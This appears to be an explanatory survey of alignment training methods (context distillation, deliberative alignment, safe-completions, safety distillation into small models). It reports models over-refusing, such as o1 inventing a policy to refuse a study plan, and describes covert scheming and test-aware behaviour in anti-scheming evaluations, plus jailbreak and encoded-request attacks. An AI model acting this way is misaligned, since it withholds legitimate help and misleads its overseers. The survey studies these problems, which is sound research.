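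Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead. The student responds to a question without the principles. The teacher, which has the principles in its prompt, then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(s_t\,\|\,q_t\big)\right]$$

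where $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens. For token $t$, $s_t$ is the student's probability distribution and $q_t$ is the teacher's, both given the part of the answer before that token. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training questions and the student's answers to them.

The student now comes first in the divergence, which is why researchers call this the reverse divergence and the original one the forward divergence. Both are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they penalize different mistakes. Here are an imaginary teacher's verdicts on the tea and two students that fail to match them:

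| | Man slightly at fault | No one at fault | Girlfriend at fault | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Narrow student | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The broad student often gives a verdict that the teacher almost never gives, and the reverse divergence penalizes this heavily. The narrow student gives the teacher's second verdict much less often than the teacher does, and the forward divergence penalizes this more. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that the reverse divergence suits safety training, where the aim is to rule out bad answers, not to reproduce every good one. On a dilemma with two reasonable verdicts, the reverse divergence could make a student more consistent by suppressing one of them.

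Ye and colleagues tested the method with prompts for answering medical questions and for detecting hateful posts. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7% on detecting hateful posts without the prompt and 75.3% with it. The trained student, without the prompt, scored 77.2% with ordinary context distillation and 79.6% with the on-policy version. The on-policy version also caused less forgetting. When a smaller student learned the prompt about hateful posts, its accuracy on medical questions stayed about four points higher than with ordinary distillation.

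These students beat the prompted model, apparently exceeding the ceiling. Ye and colleagues attribute similar results in mathematics and games to the student's practice on training examples the prompted model had never seen. The advantage mostly disappeared when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, used the same two sets of questions with prompts optimized for each model. Their on-policy students scored below the prompted originals in seven of eight comparisons and led by 1.6 points in the other, which is roughly consistent with the ceiling.

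On-policy training has its own weakness on long answers. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in a response when the student has started badly, because the teacher has to continue from the student's text. If the student has already written three sentences clearing the man with the tea, even a teacher with the principles in its prompt may clear him too.

### When the prompted teacher is too cautious

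A student also inherits the prompt's side effects. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, distilled a safety constitution into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can also read images. Judges then compared the student's answers with the original model's. The student won 64.5% of the comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change.

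One question was about how circuses train elephants. The original model described the techniques and called them abusive. The student said it could not help, briefly condemned the practice and offered to recommend animal sanctuaries. Its answer sounds more ethical but is less useful to someone who wants to understand what is wrong with circuses.

Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to the teacher, which already wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers when the constitution was in its prompt. Training with the reverse divergence then concentrated the student on the most typical of these answers. Adding a forward divergence term preserved most of the helpfulness (45.9%) but removed nearly all of the safety gain (50.8%).

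Their remedy is to retrain the teacher first. They fine-tuned it, with the constitution in its prompt, on a mix of the original model's ordinary answers and safer answers that stronger models wrote and the original model reworded. A student of this teacher won 77.8% of comparisons on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. Because the stronger models supplied new material, the model is no longer learning only from itself and the constitution.

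*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead varies the prompt, using one text for harmful requests and another, which encourages helpfulness, for harmless ones. To choose the safety text, it tries several and measures how often each turns an unsafe answer from the teacher into a safe one. A developer without an answer key could not choose a text for moral dilemmas this way.

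### Putting the principles back in the prompt

Wang and colleagues found that a model that has absorbed a prompt often does worse when it can also read it. They tested on-policy students in 14 combinations of model and task, and giving the prompt back clearly lowered performance in eight of them. They define harm as the share of questions answered correctly without the prompt that the student gets wrong with it.

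| Student and task | Score without prompt | Score with prompt | Harm | Harm with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 77.1% | 75.0% | 10.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, box-pushing puzzles | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B, navigation game | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% | 13.3% |

The training loss explains how this can happen. It compares the student's answers without the prompt to the teacher's answers with it, and places no constraint on what the student does when it has the prompt too. Wang and colleagues add a term, which they call No-Context Anchoring, to cover this case:

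$$L = L_{\text{on-policy}} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\text{sg}[s]\,\|\,s^{c}\big)$$

The new term pulls the student's answers with the prompt, $s^{c}$, toward its answers without the prompt, $s$. The operator sg keeps $s$ fixed within this term, and $\beta$ sets the term's strength. The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The share of questions the student got right both with and without the prompt rose by 5.3 points.

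In the navigation game, anchoring removed most of the help the student was still getting from the prompt, and the student's success rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. If anchoring also makes a student less responsive to similar texts, a student might keep following the old principles after a developer revises them and puts the corrected version in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used a fixed text for each task, so they don't show whether this would happen.

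### Whether the principles hold on new cases

Developers also distill descriptions of character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements, for characters such as sarcastic, loving or secretly malicious assistants. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with a constitution in its prompt, and a small student model answered the same questions without it. Training made the student more likely to answer like the teacher and less likely to give its original answers. Unlike the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, this method used the contrast between good and bad replies. Each student then generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them.

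The characters remained recognizable on new questions. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. On average, a classifier recognized the intended character more often in the trained models than in models that had the character only in their prompts. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in an ordinary voice and the trained model had to continue. Recognition scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the three students after distillation alone and from 0.86 to 0.95 after the extra step.

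This is better evidence about style than about judgment. A classifier can recognize a sarcastic or poetic reply without assessing whether its advice is good. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the trained versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content.

Training different models on the same description also makes them more alike. Maiya and colleagues measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to display. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. If the models' moral errors also converge, a panel of such models would provide fewer independent votes.

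Some of the most relevant evidence on new moral cases comes from Anthropic, which trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in its misconduct test. The model's score on that test improved, but it did no better in automated audits that the training had not targeted, so scores on a familiar test can be misleading. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably cut misconduct by more than a factor of three, even though this material looked nothing like the test.

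Training on these documents differs from context distillation because the model learns directly from text about the principles, without a prompted teacher. The documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification, and then on examples of good behavior. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

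The same set of verdicts can therefore teach different principles. A model may also be able to recite the right principle without having learned to apply it. Willison recounts that before Anthropic published its constitution, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its prompt, but reciting a text tests only memory. To find out which principle a student has learned from the tea quarrel, a developer needs cases where the candidate principles give different verdicts. If the friend wants to drive home after four beers, a student that has learned never to press an adult who has already chosen will let him, while one that has learned the narrower principle, with its exception for danger to others, will try to stop him.

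## Reasoning over a written specification and training on the reasoning

A student trained only on revised replies has to infer the principle behind them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, reduces the need for this inference by training the student on a reasoning trace that cites the relevant policy and applies it to the request, followed by the answer. After training, the student can recall the policy and reason from it even when its prompt contains only the request. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, hope that this makes models "right for the right reasons".

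### One request through the pipeline

OpenAI's own summary, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), shows o1 handling a request written in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoded, it asks for the best payment method for the user's porn site, one so hard to trace that the police can't find them. The case is borderline because running such a site may be legal, and choosing a payment method is ordinary business. If the request were in the training set, it would go through these steps:

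1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. This is the generator. On its own, it would probably decode the message and recommend something.
2. Each safety-related request has a category, such as illicit behavior. OpenAI puts the policy text for that category into the system prompt, ahead of the request.
3. The generator writes a trace and an answer. The trace that OpenAI published comes from the finished o1, but a good one at this stage would look similar. It decodes the message, notes that the site itself might be legal, and settles on the wish to hide from the police as the real problem. It then cites the policy against helping people break the law, and the answer is a refusal.
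4. A grader, which is another language model with the policy in its own prompt, scores the result. OpenAI discards the low-scoring examples, such as a reply that recommends an anonymous payment service.
5. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt. The request, the trace and the answer remain.
6. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the trace and the answer from the request alone.
7. In reinforcement learning, the student answers further requests without the policy, and the same grader scores the results.

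People write the policies, but nobody writes or labels the answers. The grader replaces the human labelers used in ordinary safety training. A standard reward model learns from people's choices between replies, so it rewards whatever pattern it found in those choices. A policy-aware reward model reads the rule each time it grades, so a developer can in principle change what it rewards by editing the rule.

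### What the trace adds

For a request $x$, a trace $c$ and an answer $r$, fine-tuning raises

$$\log p_\theta(c, r \mid x) = \log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \log p_\theta(r \mid x, c)$$

The first term teaches the student to recall the right policy when it sees the request, and the second teaches it to derive the answer from that policy and the facts of the case. Training on answers alone raises only $\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$, and the student can raise it by learning to refuse whenever someone writes "untraceable". It would also refuse a whistleblower who wants to contact a newspaper safely. OpenAI draws the same contrast between its method and earlier ones such as Constitutional AI.

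The loss weights every token of the trace equally, so a student can reduce it by memorizing the policy's wording without getting better at applying it. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticizes current methods for weighting the rules and the subsequent analysis equally in training.

### The first results

OpenAI credits deliberative alignment for o1's ability to reason about safety policies. The *o1 System Card*, by OpenAI (2024), compares o1 with GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers:

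| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers, standard requests | 99% | 100% |
| Avoids unsafe answers, harder requests | 71% | 92% |
| Avoids unsafe answers, toxic real conversations | 95% | 98% |
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 92% | 94% |
| Avoids unsafe answers, requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Answers harmless requests with images | 48% | 96% |

On the harder requests, unsafe answers fell from 29% to 8%, and o1 was no more likely to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). With images, it became far more willing to help and slightly less safe.

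The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much of the change comes from the method. Guan and colleagues' ablations, which left out parts of the training, are more informative. They found that fine-tuning on the traces gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning. They also report strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training. The ROT13 request illustrates how that could work, since a policy written about ordinary English applies unchanged once the model has decoded the message.

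More reasoning when the model is used also helps. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer about prompts designed to make them misbehave. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell toward zero, though there were important exceptions. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the attacks used to test o1 had mostly been devised against models that don't reason about their policies, and that people would soon design attacks for models that do.

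### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI trained o3 with the same method, but its reasoning had a weakness because the training taught it to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked it twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 reasoned about the request both times, but it answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise and refused when the prompt sounded slightly more sinister.

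For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept the pipeline and changed what it teaches. The generator now chooses between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well the reply follows the policy, $s$, and another how much it helps the user, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

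$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores, three replies to the payment request might fare like this:

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an anonymous payment service | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Won't help with hiding from the police, but explains how adult sites take payments lawfully | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A grader that checked only for a correct refusal would have passed the second reply. OpenAI also rewrote the policy on wrongdoing, changing the test from whether the user was asking for advice or instructions to whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier.

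Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training. Three to five people judged each of 2,000 pairs of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Because the reviewers used their own sense of what is safe, their ratings are better evidence of improved judgment than a score from a grader that reads the policy. But both models had learned to reason over a policy. The improvement came because people at OpenAI noticed that the old rule and reward were poor and replaced them.

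OpenAI now also measures how well its models follow the Model Spec, a much broader document that covers honesty, style and conflicting instructions as well as safety. Guo and Wolfe describe the test suite in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), used model judges to score 16 models on written specifications. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution.

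### Applying a rule and judging it

Deliberative alignment improves the kind of judgment a conscientious official needs. The model learns to recognize disguised requests, find the rule that covers a case and apply it consistently. These skills are part of what Kilov and colleagues mean by moral reasoning, since a model has to spot the features of a case that matter. However, the people who wrote the policy have largely weighed the competing considerations before the model sees the request. They decided, for example, how much a person's privacy counts against law enforcement.

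The limit on context distillation described in the previous section applies to the fine-tuning stage, where the student can at best match the generator with the policy in its prompt. Reinforcement learning can take the student further, but only toward higher scores from a grader that checks adherence to the policy. If the policy is unwise, this training makes the student follow it more reliably. Lazar's tests, in which GPT models refused to help people get around unjust rules, may show this effect.

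Mowshowitz thinks deliberative alignment is an excellent way to get an AI to follow a fixed set of rules, but he would be frightened to see a developer rely on it to find rules we would want an AI to follow. Guan and colleagues claim less for the method. They expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing and see precise adherence to the current ones as practice for cases where strict adherence will matter much more.

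### Where the specification runs out

#### Silence

When no policy covers a case, a model trained to cite policies may invent one. OpenAI used a monitor to check 102,443 of o1-preview's replies to synthetic prompts for signs of deception. In 91 of them, the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In the published example, a user asked for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that institutions warn against cheating with AI and that a study plan counts as an assessed piece of work, concluded that writing one would be "doping", and refused in one line.

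Fewer than one reply in a thousand had this problem, but the monitor checked for deception, so it would have missed an invented policy that the model applied openly. The risk is probably greater with moral dilemmas, because a student that has learned to settle every question by citing a rule might invent one when no policy applies. Asked about tea, which no safety policy mentions, it might make up a rule about caffeine.

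#### Vagueness

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. They gave three leading models the full Model Spec and asked them to grade whether replies from OpenAI's models complied with it. Each pair of graders agreed on only 68% to 77% of replies. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

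Most of the disagreements between graders that Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than carelessness. In one case, a model refused a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang with emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the spec, which lets an assistant push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not, because the spec also lets users transform their own material. A student model trained with either grader would learn that grader's reading as if it were the rule.

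A specification can also be too coarse to distinguish a good reply from a poor one. When someone in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, yet the graders found them all equally compliant. GPT-5's separate score for helpfulness should catch such differences.

#### Conflict

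In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (October 2026), Xie, Pawagi and colleagues checked the August 2026 version of the Model Spec for contradictions. The Spec ranks its sections by level of authority, which settles conflicts between levels, so they looked only for conflicts within a level. They split the text into 405 rules and grouped the related ones. To report a conflict, Claude Opus 5 had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply, argue that no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the text resolves the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

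One of the five arises when a developer wants the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" translated for a program that will read the output automatically. One rule is to return only the translation, and another is to point out false premises. A different conflict is closer to the quarrel about tea. A mother describes behavior that put her child at risk and then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One passage permits polite reassurance where the truth might worsen someone's self-image, while another says the assistant is not there to flatter. A model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, since the first only permits reassurance. But the model also needs to determine whether reassuring her would be acceptable, and the text leaves that open.

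The audit also suggests that models can misread a specification when nobody structures the task. When Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the whole document and asked for conflicts, two versions of the test produced 25 reports, all of them mistaken, often because the model had overlooked a nearby exception. Checking the document section by section found only one of the five real conflicts, because most of the clashing rules are far apart. A similar problem could affect deliberative alignment, which tailors the policy text to the request's category. If a detailed rule from another category also applies, it may be missing from the prompt, and the student will then learn to answer as though the rule did not exist.

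### When generator and grader share a misreading

Filtering helps only if the grader catches mistakes that the generator makes. Suppose the generator misreads the policy in 200 of 1,000 traces. A grader that catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the good traces leaves 40 bad traces among 760, or about 5%. If the grader instead misreads the policy the same way in 150 of the 200 and passes them all, but still catches 80% of the other 50, then 160 bad traces remain among 880. That is about 18%, only slightly below the 20% before filtering.

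Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the grader rewards the misreading whenever it appears. If the same grader also measures adherence, the measured adherence rises as this happens. Mowshowitz raises this objection about the whole training loop, arguing that because the model judges its own outputs without human feedback, any early mistake will become entrenched and spread. People check the results afterwards, but he expects these checks to catch roughly what older methods already caught.

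Zhang and colleagues describe what looks like such a shared mistake. Five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Model Spec included an instruction to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and a similar example in which the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. A grader from the same model family might well have approved the refusals. The case is open to dispute because the document also emphasizes factual accuracy. Xie and colleagues also note that a model's behavior can depart from a specification for reasons unrelated to how it interprets the text.

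Using grader models from several companies would expose some of these mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, such graders disagreed about compliance often enough for their disagreement to be a useful warning. A developer could send the replies they disagree on to the people who maintain the specification, but would still need human readers to catch passages that all the models misread in the same way.

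### Unforeseen cases

Defenders of the method can grant that every specification has gaps and still prefer the method to training on labels. OpenAI argues that a model trained on labels has to infer the standard from examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries unclear. A model that has learned the rule and its purpose can reason from them when a case resembles none of the examples.

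There is decent evidence for part of this. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) points to many studies in which models trained on plain refusals failed against unfamiliar attacks. In Anthropic's experiments with synthetic documents, the specification a model learned about beforehand influenced the values it took from later examples, which also suggests that stated reasons can steer generalization. But the models learned those specifications in an earlier training stage, not from reasoning traces, and the result shows only that reasons change what a model learns, not that they improve its judgment.

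*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* put the method through a harder test. It taught o3 and o4-mini a specification against covert actions, such as lying, falsifying work or hiding that they broke a rule, and tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. Covert behavior fell sharply but did not disappear. Part of the drop probably came from the models recognizing that they were being tested, and later training for other abilities reversed some of the improvement. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also found unsafe behavior in models trained this way, and traced it to the base models they started from.

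Reasoning can also lead a model away from the rule. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code sometimes reason their way into complying with harmful requests by assuming that the user means well. Those models were not trained with deliberative alignment, but o1 was, and its reasoning led it to wrongly refuse the study plan.

The reply therefore holds up fairly well when a familiar wrong takes a new form, because the rule is settled and the difficulty is seeing that it applies. It is much weaker when the rule doesn't settle what to do. One of Mowshowitz's readers asks what a model that has learned "don't do X" should do when an action has a small chance of causing X, or when every option breaks some rule. The reader thinks that either the model must fall back on its own common sense, or people must try to write down every relevant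 principle, which they will not get right. If the model falls back on common sense, the verdict depends on the judgment the generator had before anyone showed it a policy.

These experiments mostly concern requests that nearly everyone agrees a model should refuse or answer. To test moral advice, a developer could train two students on the same verdicts, one with traces that reason from a specification and one with the answers alone, and then give both students dilemmas that the specification's authors never considered. Experts who had not read the specification would compare the replies. If they preferred the first student's advice only on dilemmas close to the written rules, that student would have learned little from the traces beyond the specification itself.

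## Passing safety reasoning to smaller models

In deliberative alignment, a capable reasoning model can write the traces for its own training. Many developers have no such model, so they train a small model on the traces of a larger one. The small model can improve this way without surpassing the larger one. Suppose the small model has always judged the man with the tea blameless, while the larger model, with a page of principles in its prompt, finds him slightly at fault. If training makes the small model give that verdict too, it judges better than before by those principles, but only as well as the larger model.

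Most of the evidence again comes from safety training, where researchers can at least tell whether the student has improved.

### From half a million requests to a thousand examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, describe how they built a very small training set from a large pool of requests:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
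2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. For each category, the researchers had written a policy based on the usage rules of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, received each request with its policy and wrote a trace and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether they applied only the relevant rules, and on the soundness of the reasoning. The researchers kept the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three, about 6% of the total.
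5. To preserve variety, they repeatedly removed an example whose source and category were both overrepresented, until 1,000 remained.
6. They fine-tuned the students on the requests, traces and answers, without the policies.

The five student models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On average, their share of safe replies rose from 54% to 94%, while their scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell by 1.1 points. The smallest student gained 54.5 percentage points in safety and the largest gained 27.7, mainly because the largest was much safer to begin with.

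The researchers tested some of their selection rules on the two smallest students. Training on a thousand examples with middling scores raised the average share of safe replies from 41% to 80%, and training on a thousand with top scores raised it to 92%, so choosing the top-scoring examples added about 12 points. Citing policies may have helped too. Training on SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose DeepSeek-R1 traces don't cite explicit policies, raised the share to only 67% with a thousand examples and 71% with all 40,000. But SafeChain also uses different requests, so the policies may not explain the whole difference. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rule about variety.

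A model can also score high on safety by refusing too much, and the students did start to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful. To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, and added up to 915 of them, with answers, to the training data. In two students, the share of borderline harmless requests answered rose from 69% to 78%, but the share of safe replies fell from 94% to 90%.

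### Discussion before distillation

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) tests whether discussion produces better traces for training. Its method, AIDSAFE, uses copies of Mixtral 8x22B for every step. One copy lists the good and bad intentions a user might have. Another writes reasoning steps and a draft reply that follow five short policies on matters such as fraud and physical harm. Two agents then take turns correcting this draft for up to three rounds, stopping early if one agrees with the other. Unlike the agents in most multi-agent debates, they work on one shared draft and never vote.

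Finally, a refiner removes repetition, overthinking, and reasoning that is deceptive or conflicts with the policies. This shortens the average trace from about 900 tokens to 600. In one published example, a gardener asks how to make rodent poison. The reasoning in the refined trace is that the user wants to get rid of pests, but a homemade poison could hurt people and other animals, so the response should suggest safer alternatives.

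A grading model scored how faithfully the traces followed the policies, on a scale from 1 to 5. Traces from AIDSAFE averaged 4.27, and traces that Mixtral 8x22B wrote in a single attempt averaged 3.85. The AIDSAFE traces already scored 4.07 before the agents began discussing and correcting them, so about half of the improvement came earlier, probably from listing the user's intentions. Discussion raised the score to 4.31, and the refiner then lowered it slightly. Scores for relevance, coherence and completeness hardly differed between the two methods.

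Kumarage and colleagues generated traces and replies for 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones. They used nine-tenths of them to train two 7-billion-parameter students, one without prior safety training (Mistral-7B) and one with it (Qwen2.5-7B). They label Mistral-7B "Mixtral" in their results. For comparison, they trained the same models on the datasets' original replies, without traces.

| | Mistral, before | Mistral, original replies | Mistral, AIDSAFE | Qwen, before | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, AIDSAFE |
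|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, requests like those in training | 76.0% | 79.6% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe replies, unsafe requests from real users | 31.0% | 33.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Safe replies, attempts to bypass safety training | 51.1% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 72.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 12.4% | 8.2% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
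| General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.4% | 31.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.5% |

Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data* reports an average safety gain of 96% for Mistral. This is the average of the relative increases on the three safety tests, and most of it comes from the test of real users' requests, where the share of safe replies nearly tripled. Across the three tests, the average share of safe replies rose from 53% to 92%.

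The comparison with the original replies doesn't show what the traces contributed, because the replies changed too. Qwen became much less safe after training on the original replies, so they may have been poor examples.

Qwen also lost general ability. Its MMLU score fell by 15 points with AIDSAFE and by 20 with the original replies, so the traces were probably not the main cause. Kumarage and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting during the extra training and to over-refusal. Mistral lost only one point, but it had started at 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

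A comparison with single-attempt traces gives better evidence about the effect of deliberation. Students trained on traces that Mixtral 8x22B wrote in one attempt were about as safe as the AIDSAFE students but refused considerably more harmless requests. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that the single-attempt traces contain only superficial reasoning about the policies, and that the students overfit to them.

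If that is right, amplification improved the part of the task that takes the most judgment. Teaching a model to refuse is fairly easy, but to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, the model has to consider what the user probably wants. However, discussion may not be the only cause of the improvement. AIDSAFE also lists innocent intentions at the start and removes overthinking at the end, and both steps could reduce over-refusal. A single model that listed intentions and then revised its own draft, using the same amount of compute, might do just as well.

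Later training can undo part of this benefit. Kumarage and colleagues then trained their Mistral student to prefer good traces over bad ones. The student's own samples were nearly all faithful to the policies, so the researchers produced the bad traces by planting misleading beliefs in its prompt. Safe replies to real users' unsafe requests rose from 86% to 94%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 19%. When the researchers used ordinary samples as the bad traces instead, the student refused up to 48% of harmless requests.

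### What students keep from their base model

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tested seven teachers, most of them between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and six students between 0.5 and 14 billion. All the students learned from traces about the 41,000 requests from which Wang and colleagues selected STAR-1. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to these requests, but their students were not consistently safer. Some teachers had little success with particular students, even when the two shared a base model.

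The teacher's size mattered more for general ability. When a student with 14 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion, its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48–57%. A developer should therefore avoid taking traces from a model much weaker than the student, even if those traces teach the student to refuse.

Training also left some of the old behavior in place. Students sometimes wrote their reasoning but still complied with a harmful request. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced mostly safe ones. The student's next-token probabilities were also closer to the base model's in unsafe answers than in safe ones.

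The paper's remedy uses this resemblance when someone asks a question, without further training. The student writes eight answers. Both the student and its base model then process each answer, and the developer records their internal activations at the last token. If $h_i$ is the student's list of activations for answer $i$ and $h_i^0$ is the base model's, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{h_i \cdot h_i^0}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_i^0\|}$$

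The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The developer keeps the answer with the lowest similarity. This method reduced successful attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on three tests, compared with taking a single answer. It still worked after reinforcement learning, which suggests that further training had not removed the old behavior. It did not help much against attacks that adapt to the model's replies, cutting their success rate from 68% to 66% for one student and leaving it at 18% for another.

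Choosing the answer the student was most confident in made the problem worse, raising successful attacks by 46% to 87%. The most confident answer may come from habits the training was supposed to change, and a majority vote could strengthen those habits too.

The remedy lowered scores by about 8% in school mathematics and 11% in general knowledge, probably because the base model was often right on those questions. The same problem would arise with moral dilemmas, because the rule treats the base model's view as the mistake. If the small model was right to give the man with the tea credit for his good intentions, choosing the answer furthest from its old view could discard a sound consideration.

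### Learning from its own traces

A student can also improve without a larger teacher. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put an instruction in front of each harmful request, telling the student that the request was harmful and to refuse it. The student then wrote its own reasoning and refusal, while it answered harmless requests as usual. A separate safety model removed unsafe answers, and the researchers trained the student on the rest without the instruction. This is a form of context distillation with an added filter.

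The argument for using the student's own text is that it changes the student less. Let $p$ be the student's original distribution over answers to a request, $a$ the share of those answers that the filter accepts, and $p^{+}$ its distribution over the accepted ones. For any other source $r$ of acceptable answers,

$$D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log a + D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

If the filter accepts a quarter of the student's answers, the first term is about 1.39, wherever the training answers come from. The second term is zero only when the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own accepted answers. Using a teacher that writes differently increases the distance, even if its answers are just as safe. The instruction to refuse also shifts the distribution somewhat, but without it the filter might accept very few answers to harmful requests.

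| Training data | Qwen3-8B, errors | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, errors | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 76.1% | 39.1% | 67.7% |
| SafeChain, traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1, traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 15.4% | 78.6% | 13.6% | 64.5% |
| The student's own traces | 4.5% | 78.4% | 19.1% | 67.6% |

The error rate averages three rates of harmful replies and one rate of over-refusal. Training the student on its own traces gave the lowest error rate for six of the seven models. The comparison with SafeChain is the fairest because both methods used the same requests. STAR-1 did better on one model, but with a larger loss in reasoning ability.

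Teachers similar in size to the student can also harm it. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from traces by a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. A mismatch like this may also partly explain the drop in Qwen's MMLU score after AIDSAFE, since its training text came from a different family of models.

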